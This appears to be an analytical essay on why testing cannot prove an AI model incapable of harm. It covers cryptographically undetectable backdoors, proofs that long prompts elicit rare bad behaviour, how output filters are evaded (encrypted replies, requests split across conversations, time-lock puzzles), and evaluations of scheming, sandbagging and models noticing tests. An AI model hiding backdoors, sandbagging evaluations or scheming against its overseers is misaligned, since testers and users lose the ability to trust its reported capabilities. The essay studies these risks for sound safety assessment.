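The second construction is undetectable even to an efficient tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models, classifiers with one hidden layer whose features come from random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. One weakness is that the key is the same change for every input, so anyone who sees an altered input beside its original can copy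 it.

Neither theorem is about generative models. The signature trick would carry over easily to a chatbot that releases forbidden text when a prompt contains a valid signature, but hiding the mechanism from someone who can read the weights is harder. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that this method depends on a form of program scrambling that is far from practical, and that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

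Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for networks with many layers. Even a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the backdoor is there. The result applies to networks that take whole numbers as inputs and have a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, followed by layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key holder can take any input to such a network and find a different one that gives almost the same output. This could fool a recognition system, but it wouldn't make a chatbot reveal anything.

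*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) brings the 2022 method closer to practice by applying it to modern image classifiers, including transformers. In one test, a trigger made a backdoored network mistake one type of blood cell for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean network. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98%.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

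*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The paper credits Or Zamir with the comparison.

Suppose a program that adds numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels u. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

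The 2024 methods do something similar for trained models, using only queries. They work when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. The correct answers to the questions people ask a chatbot have no known structure of this kind.

Another remedy is to control the training. The 2022 paper suggests that the customer supply the random numbers and that the trainer prove it ran the agreed procedure. This suits a customer who is only renting computers. It helps much less when the trainer also designs the procedure, as the developer of a commercial chatbot does. A third option is to add random noise to each input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can build a backdoor that survives it.

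### Talking a model into bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that a long enough prompt can bring out bad behaviour that training has made rare. They describe the model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, with a small share α, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

A prompt s changes the shares according to Bayes' rule:

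odds of the bad part after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the bad part would be much likelier than the good part to write the prompt, the prompt raises its share. Let β be the least amount by which each further sentence from the bad part raises the logarithm of these odds, on average. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is then enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's level:

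(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Suppose the bad part starts with a share of one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so the share reaches 33% after four sentences and 99% after five. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. After a few of these, the original began to behave badly too. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

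"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" summarises its theorem as showing that prompts can elicit any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Harding and Sharadin's hypothetical model UNIFORM gives every text some probability, yet no prompt changes what it does. The theorem applies only if the model can be divided into a good part and a bad part, the bad part keeps behaving badly whatever comes before, and the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets. These conditions fit an attitude, such as hostility, better than a skill, because a model that occasionally writes a working exploit by luck need not contain a part that writes one every time.

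The theorem also doesn't cover a model from which training has removed the behaviour completely. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. But their formula gives a length that is enough to elicit the behaviour, and a shorter prompt may also elicit it.

### Filters that judge meaning

A developer who can't make a model safe may try to filter its inputs and outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably identify forbidden content by judging its meaning. For programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way.

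No filter can always tell whether a program attacks a computer. If one could, somebody could add an attack to the end of any harmless program and submit the combination to the filter. The combination attacks only if the original program finishes, so the filter would reveal whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about *every* program. A developer can still block every program the filter can't verify, though this blocks many harmless ones too. The theorem doesn't affect questions about what a program does within a time limit, because running the program for that long answers them.

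Their second argument is that if a user can tell the model to encrypt its answer, any harmless-looking reply might encode a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the reply and has to allow for every possible code must therefore block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can encode its answer correctly, which is easier with a code interpreter. A filter that also checks the prompt may detect the instructions, but working out what complicated instructions do can be as hard as working out what a program does.

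The third argument doesn't depend on a secret code. A user can ask in one conversation for an email inviting people to download an attachment, in another for a function that records keystrokes, and in a third for a function that sends a file to a remote server. Each request could be innocent, but together the answers make a tool for stealing passwords. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't examine the three answers together.

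The user has to know how to combine the pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge can be demanding. In the extreme case, a model that outputs single letters supplies the pieces of every text, but only someone who already has the text can put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling access, and for some uses a fixed list of approved prompts and replies. Their argument implies that the forbidden set Y in an inability claim should include combinations of outputs if combining them creates the danger.

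Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no filter faster than the model it protects can detect certain harmful prompts for some models. The attack uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that anyone can open but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt, which the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

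A filter could still catch the reply if its harm were obvious, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for replies whose harm is hard to recognise. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The results also don't apply to safeguards that use the model's own weights and activations.

### Claims that survive the theorems

The signature backdoor is the clearest obstacle to a universal guarantee. If one-way functions exist, an honest model and a backdoored one can give the same answer to every question a tester can find. Testing then cannot establish that no input produces the forbidden output, unless the tester has some reason to trust whoever trained the model.

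A claim that limits the number of prompts can still be true of the backdoored model. "Nobody without the key will get the output in 10,000 prompts" may hold, because finding a valid signature without the key is infeasible. It doesn't cover anyone who buys the key from the trainer, so such a claim has to specify who the users are as well as how many prompts they get.

Limits on access help in a similar way, because the surjectivity theorem is of little use to an attacker who lacks the weights and can't choose the starting noise.

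Trusted training protects some secrets even when users have the weights. If a woman's address was never in the training data and nobody could infer it from that data, the model can output it only by chance or because the user supplied it. None of these theorems changes that, because no prompt or code can extract information the model doesn't have.

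## How the standard of proof depends on the stakes

Testing can't make it certain that a model is unable to produce something, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Before we accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, we want much stronger evidence than we need to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

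Accepting a false claim that a model cannot produce something allows harm that precautions would have prevented, while rejecting a true one wastes money on precautions and may keep a useful product from people.

### A threshold from two costs

Let q be the probability, after all the evidence, that the model is capable. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not it turns out to be necessary, and prevents a harm H if the model is capable. Without the precaution the expected loss is qH, and with it the loss is C. It makes sense to treat the model as incapable only if

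qH < C, or q < C/H

H is an average over all the outcomes that might follow, including those in which nobody misuses the model. If the precaution costs $10 million and H is $10 billion, the threshold is 0.1%.

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable. The odds that it is capable are then 1 to 9, and they must fall to 1 to 999 to meet the threshold. This requires evidence that is about 111 times more likely if the model is incapable than if it is capable. An incapable model always fails the test, while a capable one fails with probability 1 − s, so a single failed test is enough only if s is at least 99.1%. If the model failed two independent tests, each with an s of 90%, q would fall to 0.11%, which is still slightly above the threshold.

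The table keeps C at $10 million and the starting probability at 10%.

| Harm avoided (H) | Threshold for q | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the model is incapable | s needed in a single test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 20% | No further evidence needed | – |
| $1 billion | 1% | 11 | 90.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 111 | 99.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | 11,111 | 99.991% |

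Few tests come close to the values in the last two rows. In the original InterCode-CTF set-up, s was at most a third, so GPT-4o was at most 1.5 times as likely to fail a task it could not solve as one it could.

Under this calculation, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. People who would rather take the certain loss than risk the larger one will want a lower threshold.

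Other institutions already set unequal standards for this reason. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, points to criminal courts, which put a heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. Emergency rooms, by contrast, accept many false alarms about heart attacks so as to miss as few real ones as possible.

### Judgments that testers make before anyone sees a probability

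A natural reply to Rudner is that scientists should only report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer seems a little hasty, because a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better answer, that testers must choose between kinds of error long before they calculate anything. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which researchers at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different counts each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request settled their disagreements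 by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and the resulting regulation may be too weak, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry.

If a model writes a program that gets most of the way into a test machine and then crashes, a grader can count it as a failure or as a near miss that a competent attacker would repair. Counting every such program as a failure will make the model look safer, and somebody who sees only the final score won't know how many of these programs there were.

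Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, dispute the argument from inductive risk. They reply that scientists' standards of evidence are not arbitrary, and that letting social values influence them would encourage wishful thinking. They also distinguish between having enough evidence for science and having enough for a practical decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend the argument against an earlier critic, on the grounds that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

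Much of this dispute can be avoided for inability claims, because the critics mainly worry about science itself, and whether to release a model is a practical decision. Testers can reduce the remaining problem by reporting the score under both a strict and a lenient grading rule, so that whoever sets the threshold can see how much the score depends on the rule.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

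Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is conditional on the soundness of the argument behind it. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second term sets a floor. Suppose a developer has an argument that, if sound, would prove that a model is incapable. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the model has a 10% chance of being capable. The probability that the model is capable is then 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. This equals the whole allowance in the $10 billion example, and more tests based on the same argument can't lower it.

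A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Apple's study of reasoning models had a flaw of this sort. It included River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve, so failing them was no evidence about the models.

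A case from particle physics had much higher stakes. Before the RHIC, an American collider, began operating, some people worried that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis was estimating.

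The safety argument had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found and corrected this gap only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The same problem affects any extremely small number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that such an estimate is wrong will be far greater than the estimate itself. Even a mathematical proof leaves some chance of error. A masked token has a probability of zero if the masking software works, but somebody still has to judge how likely the software is to work.

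Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower if the estimate is flawed, because nearly every alternative is higher. They also apply this argument to their own method. In their example, a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, and they revise it to about one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should still put the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

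### What a second line of evidence adds

A second argument helps to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw, both are flawed 0.01% of the time, and the floor falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. If half the flaws in one also affect the other, both are flawed at least 0.5% of the time, and the floor is about 0.05%. If every flaw in one also affects the other, the second argument doesn't lower the floor.

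Engineers who certify safety-critical software have studied this in more detail. In an example from Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, a test leaves a 10% doubt about a safety claim even if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. Taking the worst case, in which the claim is always false if the assumptions are, the total doubt is

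0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19

which leaves 81% confidence. More testing of the same kind reduces only the first term, so confidence can never exceed 90%. A second test with different assumptions raises it to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, but only to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81%.

Combining different kinds of evidence can give more confidence. Suppose a formal proof guarantees the claim if its assumptions hold, and there is an independent 10% chance that they don't. The proof alone gives 90% confidence, and together with the test it gives 98.1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real arguments are ever fully independent. Someone who learns that the testers misunderstood how people use the system should also wonder whether whoever wrote the proof understood what the system was supposed to do.

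Having many experts does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their figures for more than a century, even though they could check one another's work.

A second line of evidence usually, but not always, increases confidence in a claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) includes a plausible example in which a second line of evidence cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. In other examples in the paper, a second result that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often this happens with real experts and systems.

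Suppose that after a model fails a first round of tests, the testers are sure it is incapable unless their scoring software is broken. If the software is broken, the failures are uninformative and the chance that the model is capable stays at the original 10%. The testers put the chance of broken software at 1%, so q is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%. In a second round, the model scores zero on every task, including some very easy ones. Broken software would always give that result, while working software would give it one time in ten. The chance that the software is broken therefore rises to about 9%, and q rises to 0.9%.

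Combining methods therefore usually helps more when they have different weaknesses. A benchmark, a random sample of prompts and a red-teaming exercise may all depend on the same software judge and on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. A model that sandbags could appear incapable in all three. A record of what the developer filtered from the training data has other weaknesses, such as documents the filter missed, so it should usually strengthen the evidence from a fine-tuning test more than another prompt search would.

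### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

Nobody knows the probabilities this reasoning depends on. No table lists how often an argument about a language model turns out to be flawed, and a starting probability of 10% may be little more than a guess.

Price replies that risk analysts routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities that come from experts' judgment. A decision to do nothing also depends on the same unknown numbers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the acceptable risk was 1 in a million, the disagreement didn't matter, because both figures were too high, but it did matter if the acceptable risk was 1 in 1,000, because only the managers' figure was low enough.

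Rough estimates can therefore be good enough when they all fall on the same side of the threshold. If experts put q anywhere between 2% and 20% and the threshold is 0.1%, the developer should take precautions. Only a range that includes the threshold, such as 0.01% to 1%, leaves the decision open.

It can also help to work backwards from the decision, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues didn't need to know the true probability to conclude that nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive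 argument for it.

Because the threshold equals C/H, anyone who claims a large enough harm can push it as close to zero as they like, and no evidence will then be sufficient. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody needs to worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, since there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it is just as likely to. Price adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. These replies work best when the person warning of harm can describe how it would happen. For an inability claim, this means describing what somebody would do with the forbidden output, and what other skills and materials they would need.

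### Who has to prove what

When the estimates include the threshold, somebody has to narrow them, and the outcome may depend on who that is.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to write a *safety case* before deploying a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a given use. The paper recommends that regulators accept lower probabilities for worse outcomes, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Price also says that anyone who wants to set aside a catastrophic risk must meet an exceedingly high standard. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists had already put the burden on developers' counterparts in environmental policy in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which says that the proponent of a risky activity, rather than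 the public, should bear the burden of proof.

The best reason for this rule is that the developer has the weights, the training records and usually the most money for testing, and it profits from the release while other people bear much of the harm. But a developer that writes its own safety case may leave out important dangers, and a reviewer may not notice the omission. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts write an opposing *risk case*, and that regulators weigh the two as in a trial.

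Others would require critics to show that a model adds risk beyond what existing tools already allow. This extra risk, called *marginal risk*, matters especially for models with published weights. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with Chinese models that anyone could already download. In the formula, H is the harm that a precaution would avoid. If people would cause 90% of a $10 billion harm anyway with other models, withholding this one avoids only $1 billion, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%.

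That is a sound reason to use a smaller H, but it doesn't mean critics should have to do the measuring, since a developer can compare its model with others at least as well as they can. The comparison can also hide harm that several developers cause together. If two of them release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. Small additions also build up, as OpenAI's researchers pointed out. Ten successive releases that each add 10% to the danger multiply it by about 2.6.

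Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives another argument against the burden on developers. In its strong form, the *precautionary principle* requires regulators to restrict an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that this principle gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A strict rule for approving medicines keeps out dangerous drugs but can also deprive patients of ones that would have helped them. According to Sunstein, the principle seems useful only because people focus on some risks and ignore others. For instance, they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit, and they tend to think of nature as benign.

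Withholding a model can do harm in the same way. If the model would have helped programmers find and fix security flaws, attackers may exploit the flaws that remain. If this cost people $500 million, on top of the developer's $10 million, C would be $510 million, and with H at $10 billion the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 5.1%.

Sunstein agrees that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. The criticism is therefore compatible with a threshold, as long as C includes everything that people lose through the precaution. When the possible harm is big enough, the burden on the developer is still heavy. With H at $1 trillion and C at $510 million, q has to be below about 0.05%.

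### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A developer that hosts a model can limit the harm from a mistaken inability claim by withdrawing the model. If the $10 billion of harm would build up evenly over ten years, and the developer would notice the problem and withdraw the model after a month, the mistake would cost about $83 million and the threshold would be 12%. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so the mistake could cost the full $10 billion and the threshold is 0.1%. The same evidence could therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

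This advantage is smaller for harms that happen all at once. Withdrawing a model doesn't help much if somebody has already used it to start an epidemic.

If the weights are published, q can also rise after release. If q is 0.05% on the day of publication and better elicitation methods add 0.05 percentage points a year, it will reach the threshold after one year, and the developer can't do anything about it. A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting has some value while evidence is coming in quickly. But waiting can also do permanent harm, because someone who dies for lack of a medicine the model would have helped to find doesn't benefit from a later release.

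Developers who can't estimate q accurately can instead leave a *margin of safety*. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that could break into a company's network should almost never fail to exploit a simple flaw in a short program, so s is much higher for the easy test than for the hard one. Failing the easy test is therefore stronger evidence of inability, and might meet the 99.1% requirement even if failing the hard test would not. Testers must still elicit the model's full ability, since a refusal or deliberate underperformance can invalidate an easy test as well as a hard one.

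Such a margin causes false alarms. Models will pass the easy test well before they can do the dangerous task, and the developer will then pay for precautions it doesn't yet need. With the costs in the main example, the developer would still break even if it took 999 needless precautions for every one that prevented the harm.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from inability as strong when the margin is large, but expect them to stop working as models improve. They think systems able to do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Developers would then have to argue that filters, monitoring and other restrictions prevent the harm, which is a claim about the whole system, not just the model.

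## What developers and regulators accept as proof

A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability has to connect a test score to a claim about harm in the world. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute set out the steps of such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to cause one, even without safeguards.

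### From the top claim down to a test score

Goemans and colleagues break this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

The safety case first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Testers can test for conventional attacks because they know what those involve, but they can't write a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer has to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be ready to take the model offline. The defeaters are that harm may arrive faster than monitoring can catch it, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This branch of the argument contains no evidence of inability, so the safety case rests partly on a promise about what the developer will do later.

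For conventional attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the risk models that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. That reasoning works better for people than for language models, because tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could recite three-quarters of a novel but failed at an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

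Nobody can test a model on real infrastructure, so the developer picks *proxy tasks*, in this case two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set needs a threshold. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the tasks and cybersecurity apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds if non-experts who also have the model stay below 40%. The best way to get such baselines is to run experiments with people, though volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. The result is also open to doubt because a company in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly.

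The developer then chooses how to run the tests. People can work with the model through a chat window, or the model can work as an agent, with or without human hints. Agent tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting.

The last claim is that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. How hard is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until accidental failures stop and further work gains little. They also want independent reviewers to read the transcripts. They acknowledge that a government may have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws, and suggest setting the thresholds low enough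 to allow for this.

Three steps have no evidence behind them, and Goemans and colleagues say so openly:

- Every attack is either conventional or novel. This is true by definition.
- If the proxy tasks and their thresholds are adequate, nothing else about the proxies could mislead.
- Careless or insufficient elicitation and deliberate sandbagging are the only important reasons for a score that is too low.

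The last of these is the most doubtful. Anthropic removes refusals from a version of each new model before testing it for dangerous biological capabilities, but in 2026 these versions still occasionally refused or underperformed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the testers made too little effort or that the model did so deliberately.

Goemans and colleagues also treat each claim as either true or false, and list assigning probabilities as future work. If the argument needs ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The model might still be harmless if one claim is false, but the safety case would no longer show it.

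### Inability to scheme

An AI system is *scheming* if it pursues its own goals and hides this from the people who oversee it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind based an inability argument on two abilities they say a model needs to do severe harm by scheming. It must be able to get around oversight, and it must understand enough about itself and its surroundings to plan this. They wrote five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either, and they concluded that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming.

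Testing prerequisites gives the argument a margin of safety, but the argument has been getting harder to make. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is still that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. It also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

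Test results are even weaker evidence when a model notices that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier Anthropic model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The figure was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model.

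### Safeguards for a capability nobody has demonstrated

Until 2025, leading developers generally released a model after concluding that it did not have the most dangerous abilities. In May of that year, Anthropic could no longer conclude this about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes trials of how much the model helped people plan the acquisition of biological weapons, as well as expert red-teaming and several sets of virology questions. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, which concerned significant help to people with basic technical training, though it did not find that the model had done so. It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger set that its policy prescribes for models above the threshold.

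OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution treated it as having High capability in biology. Three weeks later it released the gpt-oss weights, based on its finding that even a maliciously fine-tuned copy stayed below that level.

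Both precautions make the developer bear the consequences of uncertainty. Neither company said how probable the capability must be to count as not ruled out, so outsiders can't check whether later decisions follow the same standard. Anthropic has since moved further from yes-or-no thresholds. The version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card.

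### What Anthropic still ruled out in autumn 2026

Anthropic's documents from August and September 2026 leave fewer inability claims standing than its earlier ones did.

| Capability | Anthropic's position | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treats its leading models as having it | High scores on virology tests |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2) | Ruled out, "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1 | Expert ratings and recurring weaknesses |
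| Dramatically speeding up AI research | Ruled out | No sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI |
| Running covert influence campaigns | Inconclusive for Mythos 5.1 | A test that has become too easy, with simulated targets |

Anthropic no longer rules out cyberattack capability, the subject of Goemans and colleagues' template. It called Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet in cybersecurity and relied on filters to prevent misuse. The *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, contains a narrower statement, that Anthropic saw no sign the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

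Test results show why claims of inability have lapsed for known biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts average 0.22. The model still scored low on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade a manufacturer's screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten viruses. But Anthropic has little confidence in that test's automatic grading, which can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work, and it plans to retire the test.

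For CB-2, the company relies mostly on experts in biology and chemical defence, who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

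The low scores in such a panel deserve less weight than the high ones. If one chemist finds the model as useful as a specialist and another finds it useless, the second may have asked worse questions. A 4 is also hard to award, because the rater has to recognise an insight that few experts could have supplied themselves.

Another exercise came closer to testing the CB-2 definition directly. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five teams 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with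 its partner that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise.

That result is weak evidence for the capability Anthropic ruled out, because five teams is a very small sample, the task was defensive, and the specialists were not described as world leaders. Still, it doesn't support the company's conclusion, which rests instead on a list of the model's defects. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and presented guesses as figures, some of them wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward.

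An argument based on defects holds only for users who can't compensate for them. Anthropic defines CB-2 in terms of a well-resourced team, which would presumably employ competent scientists even if it couldn't recruit any of the few leading specialists. Such a team might catch many of the errors that stopped less experienced testers. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who had scientific training but were not weapons experts, produced plans that graders called marginally feasible.

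Anthropic restricted general users' access to sensitive biology rather than relying on the inability claim alone, although its policy did not require it to treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The inability claim therefore matters most for Mythos, which vetted organisations can use with fewer restrictions.

### Ruling out by comparison

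Many of these judgments compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses the more capable Fable 5 as the comparison. In September, the company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

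Comparing a new model with one that has already been evaluated saves expensive tests, and it is reasonable when the earlier evaluation was thorough and the new model is weaker in general. But the comparison repeats any mistake in the earlier evaluation, as the one between gpt-oss and o3 did. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger at the specific capability being assessed. OpenAI's researchers also noted that small differences between successive releases can add up even if none of them crosses a threshold.

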